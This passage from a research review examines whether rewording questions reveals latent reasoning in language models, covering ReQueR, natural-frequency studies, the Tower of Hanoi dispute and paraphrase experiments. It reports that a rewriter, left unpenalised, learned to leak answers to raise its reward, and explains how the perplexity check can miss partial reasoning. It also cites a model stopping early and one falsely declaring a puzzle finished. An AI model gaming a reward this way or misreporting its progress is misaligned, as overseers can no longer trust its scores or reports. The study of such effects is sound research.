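| The rewriter receives | If clearer wording alone produced the gain | If the type of answer leaked | If more specific hints leaked |
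|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Full gain | Full gain | Full gain |
| No answer | Full gain | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |
| A false answer of the same type | Full gain | Full gain | Smaller gain, and more solvers answer "ultraviolet" |
| A false answer of another type | Full gain | Smaller gain, and more solvers answer "solid-state" | Smaller gain, and more solvers answer "solid-state" |

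A false answer might also lower the score without any leak, because a rewriter given an answer that doesn't fit may write a muddled question. Researchers can check this by counting how often solvers give the particular false answer that the rewriter received. A muddled question should produce a variety of mistakes, but if "ultraviolet" becomes more common only when the rewriter was given "ultraviolet", the rewriter must be passing on information about the answer.

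## Can a rewrite do part of the reasoning?

A rewriter that has never seen the answer key can still solve part of a question and include that work in the rewrite. The solver then has less to do, so its score can rise even if it is no better at the whole problem. Psychologists faced this difficulty in the 1990s when they reworded statistics problems for people.

### A medical test in two formats

Suppose 1 percent of the women who attend a breast cancer screening have the disease. A woman with cancer has an 80 percent chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6 percent chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

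P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Most people guess far too high. In a 1982 study, Eddy gave 100 physicians a similar problem, and 95 of them answered between 70 and 80 percent.

Here is the same problem in natural frequencies, which are counts of people as a doctor might meet them over the years. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is now

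8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. They counted a solution only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16 percent of the problems when they were stated in percentages and 46 percent when they were stated in natural frequencies.

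Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that the failures with percentages don't show that people lack the ability, just as a pocket calculator that produces garbage from Roman numerals can still multiply. The analogy makes this claim of latent capability sound stronger than it is. Changing XII to 12 leaves all the multiplication to the calculator. But whoever rewrites the problem has already multiplied 1,000 by 0.01 and then by 0.80 to get "8 of those 10", and 990 by 0.096 to get "95", so the reader only has to add and divide.

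Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attributed the improvement mainly to the simpler calculation. In a later reply to critics, *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (1999), they wrote that the representation does some of the reasoning "partly outside of the mind". Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014) are more skeptical. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, they point out that natural frequencies let people bypass Bayes' theorem, so someone can get the right answer without understanding why the 1 percent matters. They cite an experiment by Lewis and Keren that kept the counts but left people to do the multiplication themselves, with statements of the form "800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive". Only 4 percent answered correctly, compared with 30 percent for natural frequencies.

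Easier arithmetic doesn't explain everything, though. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested versions in which the reader only had to divide one number by another. In one version with percentages, they told readers that 10.3 percent of women test positive and that 0.8 percent both have cancer and test positive.

| Information in the problem | Calculation left to the reader | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Two multiplications, an addition and a division | 16% |
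| Percentages, already multiplied and added | One division | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | An addition and a division | 46% |
| Natural frequencies, already added | One division | 50% |

People do better with natural frequencies that leave them two steps than with percentages that leave them one, so the format must do more than reduce the number of steps. Girotto and Gonzalez, in *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, suggest that people succeed when they can picture one group as part of another, whether the problem mentions frequencies or chances. A review by Johnson and Tubau (2015), *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, concludes that natural frequencies simplify both this picture and the arithmetic.

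The students therefore had an ability that didn't show when problems used percentages, but it was the ability to compare a part with a whole, which is much more modest than a grasp of Bayes' theorem. It also didn't improve with practice. Each student worked through 30 tasks, half of them in natural frequencies, and did slightly better on the first than on the rest. By contrast, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that training improves performance with percentages too, and someone who has learned to turn percentages into counts no longer needs the problem rewritten.

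### How ReQueR trains a rewriter

Zhou and colleagues similarly believe that language models have reasoning abilities that everyday wording fails to activate. Their method, ReQueR (Reinforcement Query Refinement), trains a rewriter to supply better wording.

The rewriter is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. It first learned to imitate 6,144 rewrites that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 produced and people then curated. This stage mostly taught it the format of reasoning step by step about how to reword the question and then writing the new version.

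The main stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It used 2,048 math problems, and each round went as follows:

1. The rewriter produces eight versions of a problem.
2. A solver, whose weights never change, answers each version.
3. A version earns one point if the solver's answer is correct, and loses one point if it makes the correct answer much more predictable.
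4. Training makes the rewriter more likely to produce versions like those that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to produce versions like those below it.

If all eight versions score the same, the rewriter learns nothing from the problem, so Zhou and colleagues match the solver to the problem's difficulty. They use three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and start each problem with the middle one. The problem goes to a stronger solver next time if the current one fails on all eight versions, and to a weaker one if it succeeds on all eight.

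The penalty in step 3 is meant to stop the rewriter from writing the answer into the question. To detect this, a separate judge model measures the perplexity of the correct answer, which is a measure of how surprising the answer is:

PPL(y* | q) = exp(−(1/L) log P(y* | q))

Here q is the question, y* the correct answer, L the answer's length in tokens, and P the probability that the judge gives to the answer. For an answer of one token, perplexity is just 1/P, so an answer with a probability of 5 percent has a perplexity of 20. The penalty applies if

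PPL(y* | x) / PPL(y* | x̃) > 5

where x is the original question and x̃ the rewrite. In other words, a rewrite loses a point if it makes the correct answer more than five times less surprising.

Zhou and colleagues tested the trained rewriter with nine solvers on seven benchmarks, six in mathematics and one in science. The rewriter raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 7.2 points over plain chain-of-thought prompting. Seven of the nine solvers were not used in training, and some came from other companies, including Meta's Llama models. So the rewriter had not just found phrases that suit one solver.

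They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 45.3 percent with the original questions, 50.4 with a rewriter trained only to imitate the samples, and 61.6 with the full method. The full method's score fell to 54.9 without choosing the solver by difficulty, and to 59.4 without the penalty.

Reinforcement learning produced most of that gain. The choice of solver may matter less than these figures suggest. In a separate test on three benchmarks with three larger solvers, average accuracy was 67.1 percent without rewriting and 70.8 percent with the full method. Rewriters trained with a single solver achieved most of that improvement, reaching 69.7 to 70.0 percent.

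### The sum from 102 to 198

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the rewriter turned a request for the sum of every multiple of 3 between 100 and 200 into a request for the sum of the arithmetic series from 102 to 198 with a common difference of 3. Zhou and colleagues classify this as resolving an ambiguity.

The ambiguity is hard to identify. "Between 100 and 200" might or might not include the two ends, but the answer is the same either way because neither 100 nor 200 is a multiple of 3. To solve the original, a solver has to find the first multiple of 3 above 100 and the last one below 200, recognize that the numbers form an arithmetic series, count the 33 terms, and multiply that count by their average, 150, to get 4,950. The rewriter did every step before the counting. The new question therefore contains intermediate results, which Zhang and colleagues' rules for a meaning-preserving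 rewrite forbid.

Suppose a solver finds the right endpoints 80 percent of the time and, once it has them, finishes correctly 90 percent of the time. If the rewriter finds the endpoints 95 percent of the time, accuracy changes as follows:

before: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

after: 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

The gain is about 14 points, though the solver is no better at either part. The gain depends only on the rewriter being better than the solver at the part it takes over.

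This doesn't prove that the solver lacked the ability to find the endpoints. It might be able to find them on their own but fail to do so within a longer calculation. A researcher could check by asking the solver only for the endpoints. If it nearly always gets them right, the rewrite probably helped it use an ability it already had. If it gets them right only 80 percent of the time, the rewriter made up for a weakness.

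Some of the other published examples leave even less to the solver:

- A question about an electrical transmission line asks for the reflection coefficient, and the rewrite supplies the formula for it.
- A question about stopping a car gives the weight in pounds, and the rewrite adds the value of gravitational acceleration.
- A programming question asks which calls would show that a procedure doesn't work, and the rewrite explains the bug and describes the kind of input that would expose it.

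These rewrites can supply reasoning that the solver lacks, although Zhou and colleagues write that their method can't do this and can only activate a solver's latent potential. A solver that had never learned the formula for the reflection coefficient could still put the numbers into it once the rewrite provided it.

Other rewrites leave all the mathematics to the solver. In one question, Daniel works at an electronics store and has a theory about how price affects the popularity of televisions. The rewrite drops Daniel but keeps the numbers and the stated relationship between price and sales, so the rewriter only had to judge what was irrelevant. If most of the gain came from rewrites like this one, the case for latent capability would be much stronger, so it would help to know the gain for each type of rewrite.

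In tests on three benchmarks, two solvers also wrote answers 5 to 17 percent shorter when given rewritten questions. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that clearer questions lead to more efficient reasoning. But answers would also get shorter if the rewriter had already done some of the steps.

### Why the penalty can miss partial work

The judge measures how predictable the answer is after the question, with no reasoning in between. This works well when the rewrite states the answer. In one test, Zhou and colleagues disguised an answer of 7 as "2³ − 1", as the word "seven" and as a sum. Perplexity fell by a factor of 17 to 33 each time, far above the limit of 5.

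All three disguised versions contained the whole answer. The numbers 102 and 198 don't, and a model that has to answer at once will probably find 4,950 about as hard to guess from them as from the original question. They help only once the solver starts to calculate. In Pass's experiment, too, most of the useful hints helped only once the model had some time to think, so the penalty would not have applied to them.

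The limit also loosens as answers get longer, because perplexity is an average over tokens. For a one-token answer, a rewrite can make the correct answer up to five times as likely without a penalty. If the judge splits 4,950 into four one-digit tokens, the rewrite can make it up to 5⁴, or 625, times as likely. In Pass's terms, the rewrite can contribute up to about 2.3 bits per answer token, or 9.3 bits in this case.

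The penalty still helps. Without it, validation accuracy rose quickly early in training and then declined, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the rewriter learning to reveal answers. Removing the penalty lowered final results by 0.6 to 2.2 points in the six comparisons they report. The penalty seems to have stopped the rewriter from revealing answers outright, but still let it do the first half of a problem.

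To check whether a rewrite has done part of the reasoning, researchers could list the numbers and formulas that appear in the rewrite but not in the original, then replace each one with a description of how to get it. For example, "starting at 102" would become "starting at the first multiple of 3 above 100". If the gain remains, it came from the clearer structure, and if it disappears, the solver needed the rewriter's results.

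### Weaker and stronger rewriters

If a rewriter does part of the reasoning, it should help most when it is better at the problem than the solver is. A gain from a weaker rewriter is harder to explain this way. ReQueR might seem to be an example, since its rewriter has 4 billion weights and improved solvers with 70 and 72 billion.

But size is a poor guide to ability here, because the Qwen3 models are newer and do very well at mathematics for their size. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a solver, it averaged 68.8 percent on five benchmarks with rewritten questions. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 65.6 percent, Qwen2.5-72B 71.0 percent and Qwen3-8B 71.4 percent. So probably only two of the nine solvers, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B, were better reasoners than the rewriter.

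| Solver | Accuracy with original questions | Gain from rewriting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 18.6% | +3.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25.9% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31.8% | +7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.3% | +5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.5% | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.1% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.4% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | +1.7 |

From Qwen3-0.6B down the table, the gain shrinks as the solver gets better, as it would if the gain came from the rewriter's own ability. The two weakest solvers gained less than Qwen3-0.6B, perhaps because they often couldn't finish a problem even when part of it was already done. But the gain could also shrink because better solvers have fewer wrong answers to correct. The gains are all between 5 and 11 percent of the questions each solver had got wrong, with no clear trend among most of the solvers, so the table fits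 both explanations.

The gains for the two stronger solvers are the best evidence in the table for latent capability, but they could also come from the rewriter's extra reasoning. The rewriter reasoned step by step before it wrote the new question, while the Qwen3 solvers wrote out their solutions with their built-in reasoning mode off. Even a weaker model may find the endpoints of a series more reliably if it reasons for longer. A fair comparison would give the solver the same amount of extra reasoning with the original question.

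Zhou and colleagues also report that a rewriter trained only with the 0.6-billion-weight solver raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by almost 4 points. They stress that Qwen2.5-72B is 120 times larger than the solver used in training, but the rewriter itself had 4 billion weights, as in all their experiments. The result therefore doesn't show that a 0.6-billion-weight model can clarify questions for a much larger one.

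When the same model rewrites and answers a question, the rewriter has no more ability than the solver. Rephrase and Respond works this way, and it left Qwen3-1.7B's average on six benchmarks almost unchanged. ReQueR raised the same average by 4 points, but its rewriter was both larger and trained for rewriting, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training. ReQueR's main results omit the most useful case, in which Qwen3-4B answers questions rewritten by a trained copy of itself.

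To separate these effects, researchers could keep the solver fixed and give it rewrites from a weaker model, an equal one and a stronger one, all with the same training. They could also sort the questions by whether the rewriter can solve them on its own. If nearly all of the gain comes from questions the rewriter can solve, it is probably passing on its own reasoning. If the solver also improves on questions the rewriter can't solve, that explanation is much less likely, although the rewriter could still have got the first few steps right.

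### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Rewording a prompt can also spare the model the last part of a problem. This happened in a dispute that began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. The paper used several puzzles, but the dispute was mostly about the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 need 255.

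The prompt asked for the complete list of moves, and a program checked each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8, and with a few more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. Shojaee and colleagues then put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same number of disks.

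In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the failures came from the required format. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens, at Lawsen's estimate of 10 per move. The test was small, and Lawsen gives no exact success rate.

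The function can be short because the method is simple. To move n disks to the third peg, the function moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. It calls itself to move each smaller stack, and the computer generates the individual moves.

Length alone can't explain the original failures. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves a model room to list the moves for 12 disks, but the failures began at 7 or 8. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

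But many of the models made illegal moves, which is different from stopping early. Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test of reasoning and non-reasoning models, shows a similar failure in Qwen3-4B. With 7 disks, the model listed 22 correct moves, then an illegal one that put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that the puzzle was finished, though solving it takes at least 127 moves.

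A list of moves can also fail because small errors accumulate. A model that makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time will complete 31 moves without an error about 73 percent of the time, but 255 moves only 8 percent of the time. To test whether randomness in the model's output caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, and it still failed at 8 disks. That makes random errors a less likely cause, but a model can make mistakes without randomness, for example by getting a disk's position wrong.

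Lawsen thinks that asking for a function instead of a list of moves kept the important part of the task the same. The function determines every move, so a model that writes it has solved the puzzle, and listing the moves only makes the answer much longer. Choosing the next move takes almost no thought once the method is known, so the number of moves is a bad measure of how hard the problem is.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long series of logical steps, and asking for a program removes that part of the task. They compare it to a calculus exam that requires students to integrate by hand. Software would give the right answers, but it wouldn't show the teacher whether the students can integrate. Code that solves the Tower of Hanoi is also so common that a model may be recalling it from its training data.

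The two experiments agree about what the models could do. If the models could already write the method as a program, it is no surprise that a description of the method didn't help them. They couldn't reliably carry it out for hundreds of moves while keeping track of the disks. The new prompt therefore revealed that the models could state a general method for a well-known puzzle, but it didn't show that they had a hidden ability to do what the first prompt asked. In Lawsen's version, the computer that runs the function produces the moves.

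Someone who needs the puzzle solved can run the program, and the model and computer together work well, but the list is a better test of whether a model can follow a long procedure without tools. The models tested were from the first half of 2025, so the puzzle size at which they failed is weak evidence about newer ones.

The exchange corrected some errors. Lawsen pointed out that another puzzle, about crossing a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution with six or more pairs of people, so the models had lost points on unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. They note that most models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

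In a further experiment, a program could tell the model where every disk is before each move and ask only for the next move. If the model then completed all 255 moves, the original failure would have come from losing track of the disks rather than from choosing badly. But the program would have done part of the work by tracking the disks, just as the rewriter did part of the work of reaching the sum of 4,950 by finding 102 and 198.

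## Do rewrites that leave the task unchanged still help?

A fair test of rewording needs a rewriter that never sees the answer, keeps the task the same and leaves the reasoning to the solver. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this in *Same Task, Different Statement*. They reworded math, logic and programming problems for eight solvers. Average accuracy rose from 56.0 to 83.6 percent when they counted only the best version of each problem. On a separate set of problems, where they chose versions by a rule fixed in advance, it rose from 61.7 to 63.8 percent.

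### Three families of rewrites

Zhang and colleagues tried three families of rewrites that were legal, or meaning-preserving, under their rules. The last column of the table shows an example of each using Dana's pens.

| Family | What the rewrite does | Versions per problem | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Lists subgoals without answering them | One | First list the combinations of packs that give 28 pens, then find the one with the fewest packs. |
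| Typed reformulation | Presents the task as another kind of reasoning, such as planning or verification | One or more | Plan an order for 28 pens that uses as few packs as possible. |
| Concept reduction | Strips away the story, at three levels that end close to symbols | Three | Minimize a + b, where 6a + 10b = 28. |

The rules forbid rewrites from including results that come from solving the problem, but turning a story into an equation is part of solving it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini wrongly judged an argument valid, then correctly judged it invalid after a rewrite put the premises into symbols. Logic students have to learn that translation, so the rewriter did part of the solving. Zhang and colleagues describe the rewriter only as a language model, so we can't compare its ability with the solvers'.

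A program checked the rewrites for missing numbers and changed units, GPT-4o compared each rewrite with its original, and people inspected samples. Two annotators then labeled 240 of the approved rewrites as legal or illegal and agreed on 95 percent of them.

That figure measures agreement, not how many rewrites were legal. But we can estimate the number of illegal labels from Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

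κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 80 typed reformulations, observed agreement was 0.938 and κ was 0.82, which implies chance agreement of about 0.66. Two annotators would have that chance agreement if each labeled about 22 percent of the rewrites "illegal", or 18 of the 80. The same calculation gives about 7 percent for concept reduction, and the overall figures leave almost no illegal rewrites for decomposition. Decomposition is therefore the cleanest test of whether wording matters when the task stays the same.

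### From the best version to a usable one

Zhang and colleagues drew two sets of 1,064 problems from eight public benchmarks, one for analysis and one for the later test. They oversampled the rarer types of problem. Each solver answered each version of a problem once, at temperature zero.

The 83.6 percent figure comes from oracle selection. Each problem had at least six versions, including the original, and a solver got credit for the problem if it answered any version correctly. Luck alone can produce a large gain this way, as the earlier best-of-six calculation showed.

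Decomposition avoids the problem because it has only one version. It raised average accuracy from 56.0 to 60.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues also report that solvers got 68.2 percent of problems right in at least one of the two wordings, which lets us count the flips:

wrong to right: 68.2 − 56.0 = 12.2 percent of problems

right to wrong: 68.2 − 60.5 = 7.7 percent of problems

Decomposition changed the result on about a fifth of the problems, for a net gain of 4.5 points. Much of that came from GPT-4o-mini, which gained 19.3 points. The other seven solvers gained 2.4 points on average, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7.

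Concept reduction reached 68.6 percent, but that figure counts the best of three versions of each problem. The same scoring affects Zhang and colleagues' findings about which family suits which type of problem. Concept reduction seemed to gain 33.7 points on problems that ask for an explanation, but again with the best of three versions counted. Decomposition's gain of 16.7 points on classification problems is more convincing because it came from a single version. Typed reformulation lowered accuracy on classification problems by 23.6 points even though its best version counted, so extra chances can't explain the drop.

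Zhang and colleagues then turned these preferences into a rule. GPT-4o read each new problem, consulted a table of which family had worked best for each type, and chose a rewrite or kept the original. It reworded 199 of the 1,064 problems, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points, or about 2 points over the whole set. When GPT-4o chose without the table, accuracy on the problems it reworded fell by 5.6 points. Choosing at random, in the same proportions as the rule, raised it by 0.8 points.

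The table therefore seems to have helped, though not equally for every solver. More than half of the total gain came from two Llama models, while GPT-5-mini went from 68.8 to 68.9 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, random choices did slightly better than the rule.

Some of the comparison figures are also hard to reconcile, though the rule's own figures are consistent with each other. Random rewriting lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 4.2 points over the whole set, but by only 0.5 points on the roughly one-fifth of problems it reworded. Nearly all of the drop must therefore have come from problems whose wording stayed the same. Either results on identical questions varied between runs by more than the rule's average gain, or the published figures contain an error.

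The 2-point gain doesn't show that the rest of the 27.6 points was due to luck. The two figures come from different problems, and the rule left more than 80 percent of them unchanged. A better way of choosing might recover more.

### Six attempts with GPT-4o-mini

Zhang and colleagues ran controls on GPT-4o-mini to see how much of the ceiling came from extra attempts. The table also includes the model's score with decomposition.

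| What the solver received | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 43.7% |
| Original, best of three attempts | 50.3% |
| Original, best of six attempts | 54.8% |
| Original and five free paraphrases, best result | 60.3% |
| Original and the stored structured rewrites, best result | 76.0% |
| Decomposition alone, one attempt | 63.0% |

Structured rewrites gained 32 points, compared with 11 for repeating the original prompt six times and 17 for free paraphrasing. So neither repeated attempts nor loose rewording can explain the whole gain. But adding more typed reformulations to the stored set raised the ceiling again, to 80.7 percent, so the number of versions also matters.

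Variety could explain some of the remaining difference. If a solver makes the same mistake every time it reads the original, a very different version may lead it to a different answer, even if that version is no better on average. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini 100 attempts at each question in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. At least one attempt succeeded on 78.5 percent of the questions when the prompt was identical each time, and on 87.0 percent when four models supplied varied ideas to add to the prompt.

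On a set of math problems, however, varied prompts gave no consistent gain when Wang and colleagues took the most common answer instead of the best one. With enough attempts, even an unlikely correct answer will appear at least once, but it will be the most common only if the model is more likely to give it than any other answer. Variety can therefore improve the best answer without improving the most common one. Wang and colleagues also found that relevant ideas helped more than rewording the question, and that repeating it word for word didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's scores with structured rewrites, paraphrases and repeated attempts fall in a similar order.

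A majority vote over the structured rewrites would be a useful further control, and people could use it without an answer key.

GPT-4o-mini solved more problems with one attempt at the decomposed version than with six attempts at the original or with five paraphrases, so neither luck nor variety explains the result for decomposition. This is the study's best evidence that wording alone can make a large difference.

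However, GPT-4o-mini's original score looks suspiciously low. It got 43.7 percent of the analysis problems right and 58.5 percent of the held-out ones, a difference of 14.8 points. For the other seven solvers, the difference ranged from −0.9 to 7.2 points. A problem specific to GPT-4o-mini, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read, may have lowered its score on the original wording. If so, decomposition might have helped partly by avoiding that problem. Repeating the controls with another solver would show whether the result is typical.

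### The tuple and the list

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of a helpful rewrite is a programming problem that asks for a tuple to be added to a list. In Python, both are sequences of values, but a program can change only the list. GPT-4o-mini first wrote a function that changed the list in place, and it failed the test. When the rewrite asked instead what the list should look like afterward, the model wrote a function that returned a new list, and it passed.

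Suppose the list is [1, 2] and the tuple is (3, 4). A reasonable function might change the original list and return nothing, return [1, 2, 3, 4], or return [1, 2, (3, 4)], with the tuple as a single item. The short request doesn't specify which the user wants. Asking about the finished list suggests that the function should return it, which is presumably what the test checked. The rewriter hadn't seen the test, so it didn't copy the answer, but it may have happened to choose the output that the test required. In that case, the rewrite clarified an underspecified question and revealed little about GPT-4o-mini's programming ability.

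The problem probably comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024) describes its problem statements as "concise but lack clarity". MBPP's original prompt format, which *LightMTP* (2026) follows, includes three tests that show what the function should return. *CHORD* (2026) also includes the tests, on the grounds that they are part of the task's specification. Zhang and colleagues used the tests only for scoring, which stopped the rewriter from seeing the answers but also withheld information that solvers normally have.

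A simple control would be to give the solver the tests with both the original and the rewritten prompts. If the rewrites no longer helped, their earlier gains came from making up for the missing tests.

Zhang and colleagues' example of a harmful rewrite has a similar weakness, because the rewrite changed the question. The original question was how a typical person would judge the cause of something at work. The rewrite turned it into a policy evaluation and added details to the scenario. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly but got the rewrite wrong. Both examples are typed reformulations, the family in which the annotators seem to have found the most illegal rewrites.

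### Simpler sentences

Other researchers have looked for the particular changes that help. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) argue that models often fail at math problems because unfamiliar sentence structure leads them to apply the wrong method, even though they can do the math. This explanation involves both latent capability and surface pattern matching.

They first tested whether solvers fail more often on complex sentences, using this score:

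complexity = (integration / discourse) + (peak storage / number of words) + discourse

Discourse counts the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in a question. Integration counts how many of these words separate each word from the one it depends on, and storage counts the words a reader still needs to complete the sentence. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the questions each of the five solvers got wrong were more complex on average than the ones it got right.

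But the first two terms are ratios and usually small, so the score mostly measures length. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", the discourse term contributes 5 and the integration term only 0.2. Longer word problems often need more steps, so solvers might fail at them even if every sentence were simple.

Williamson and colleagues then had a small Llama model reword each failed question to resemble one that the solver had answered correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.4 to 83.3 percent for Llama and from 24.0 to 35.7 percent for Granite, a weaker model.

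These gains are hard to interpret because Williamson and colleagues reworded only the failures and added any recovered answers to the old score. The score therefore could not fall, even if rewording would have spoiled some of the right answers. If Zhang and colleagues had scored decomposition this way, its gain would have been 12.2 points instead of 4.5. Williamson and colleagues also didn't try the original wording a second time for comparison.

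Some of the successful rewrites barely changed the question. In one, "47 bucks" became "47 dollars" and an "if" clause became a separate sentence. A solver that gets the question right after such a small edit may have been close to the right answer already. Williamson and colleagues outlined a better test, rewording the most complex quarter of the questions whether or not the solver had answered them correctly, but didn't have time to run it.

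### Twelve kinds of paraphrase

Han, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, compared twelve ways to reword a math problem, including failures and successes alike. They tested Llama-3.1-8B three times on 500 competition problems in each version and published the results for seven subjects. Weighting those results by the number of problems in each subject gives these overall scores for the original and six of the twelve types:

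| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step breakdown | 30.1% |
| Original | 27.4% |
| Formal or informal rewriting | 26.5% |
| Changed sentence order | 26.3% |
| Shortened text | 25.9% |
| Different objects | 20.8% |
| Metaphor | 13.1% |

Only the step-by-step breakdown beat the original. The other eleven types all scored lower, including the six that the table omits.

The step-by-step rewrites may also have supplied some of the method. In the published example, the original problem is to find how much water will dilute 30 ounces of a 30 percent acid solution to 20 percent. The rewrite outlines the solution, with steps to calculate the amount of acid, set up an equation with an unknown x, and solve for x. It also omits the 20 percent target, so a solver that saw only the rewrite could not find the answer.

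In their main experiment, Han and colleagues put the original and five paraphrases into the same prompt. With the five paraphrase types that had worked best, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.8 percent. Five randomly chosen paraphrases produced the same gain, so the choice of types made no difference for this model. GPT-4o and the larger of two Qwen models were slightly less accurate with the five best types than with the original alone.

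Llama also scored 8 points higher on the original questions in this experiment than in the comparison of single versions. These two baselines, from the same paper, therefore differed by about as much as the gain from paraphrasing.

### Edits that optimizers happened to make

Automatic prompt optimizers produce thousands of edits, which researchers can search for the kinds that tend to precede a gain. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined 2,095 revisions from one optimizer. These revisions changed the general instructions or examples, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of rewording questions.

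GPT-4o rated each prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant material. Gong and Wen compared the change in accuracy when a feature's rating rose with the change when it didn't, testing each feature separately in each of five groups of tasks. Eleven of the 60 tests had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about three.

Only two of the 60 associations tested remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. More irrelevant material was associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and more encouragement for the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of 6.2. Both results come from a single dataset, in which the model joins the last letters of words.

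Two more associations held up in a separate set of 15 tests of inserted phrases. Phrases such as "make sure to" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points in arithmetic, mostly on one of the two datasets. Requests to be brief or simple were associated with a loss of 8.3 points on logic problems.

Gong and Wen stress that these are associations and may not be effects of the edits. An optimizer doesn't edit at random. It might add "check your work" only after a prompt scores badly. If the low score was partly bad luck, the next score will tend to be higher even if the phrase does nothing. If the optimizer instead adds the phrase when a run is going wrong for some other reason, the phrase will look harmful.

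Gong and Wen weighted revisions so that prompts with and without each edit were similar in length, number of examples, room for improvement and other recorded features. Weighting can't correct for things they didn't record, such as the failures the optimizer had just processed. Optimizers also make several edits at once. If a revision adds a warning, removes an example and adds a request for written steps, you can't tell from its score which change mattered.

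An experiment can avoid both problems by testing the same prompt with and without one phrase. Gong and Wen ran a small one with a Qwen model on 25 grade-school math problems. An instruction to reason step by step and mark the final answer raised accuracy from 28 to 60 percent. In the optimizer's records, step-by-step phrases were associated with a loss of 4.8 points on math, though not statistically significantly. The new instruction was more structured than the optimizer's phrases, so the results don't directly contradict each other. It also changed two things at once, and marking the answer could have raised the score just by helping the scoring program find it.

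## Does the gain depend on meaning, or on form and familiarity?

A reworded question usually differs from the original in both meaning and form, so it's hard to tell which difference raised the score. Researchers can separate the two by changing a prompt without adding meaning. The simplest way is to repeat the text of the question within the same prompt.

### Asking the same question twice

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried this with seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They told the models not to reason before answering. They used five published benchmarks and two lookup tasks of their own. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and they ran each of these twice, once with the options after the question and once with the options before it. That makes ten tests per model, or 70 in all.

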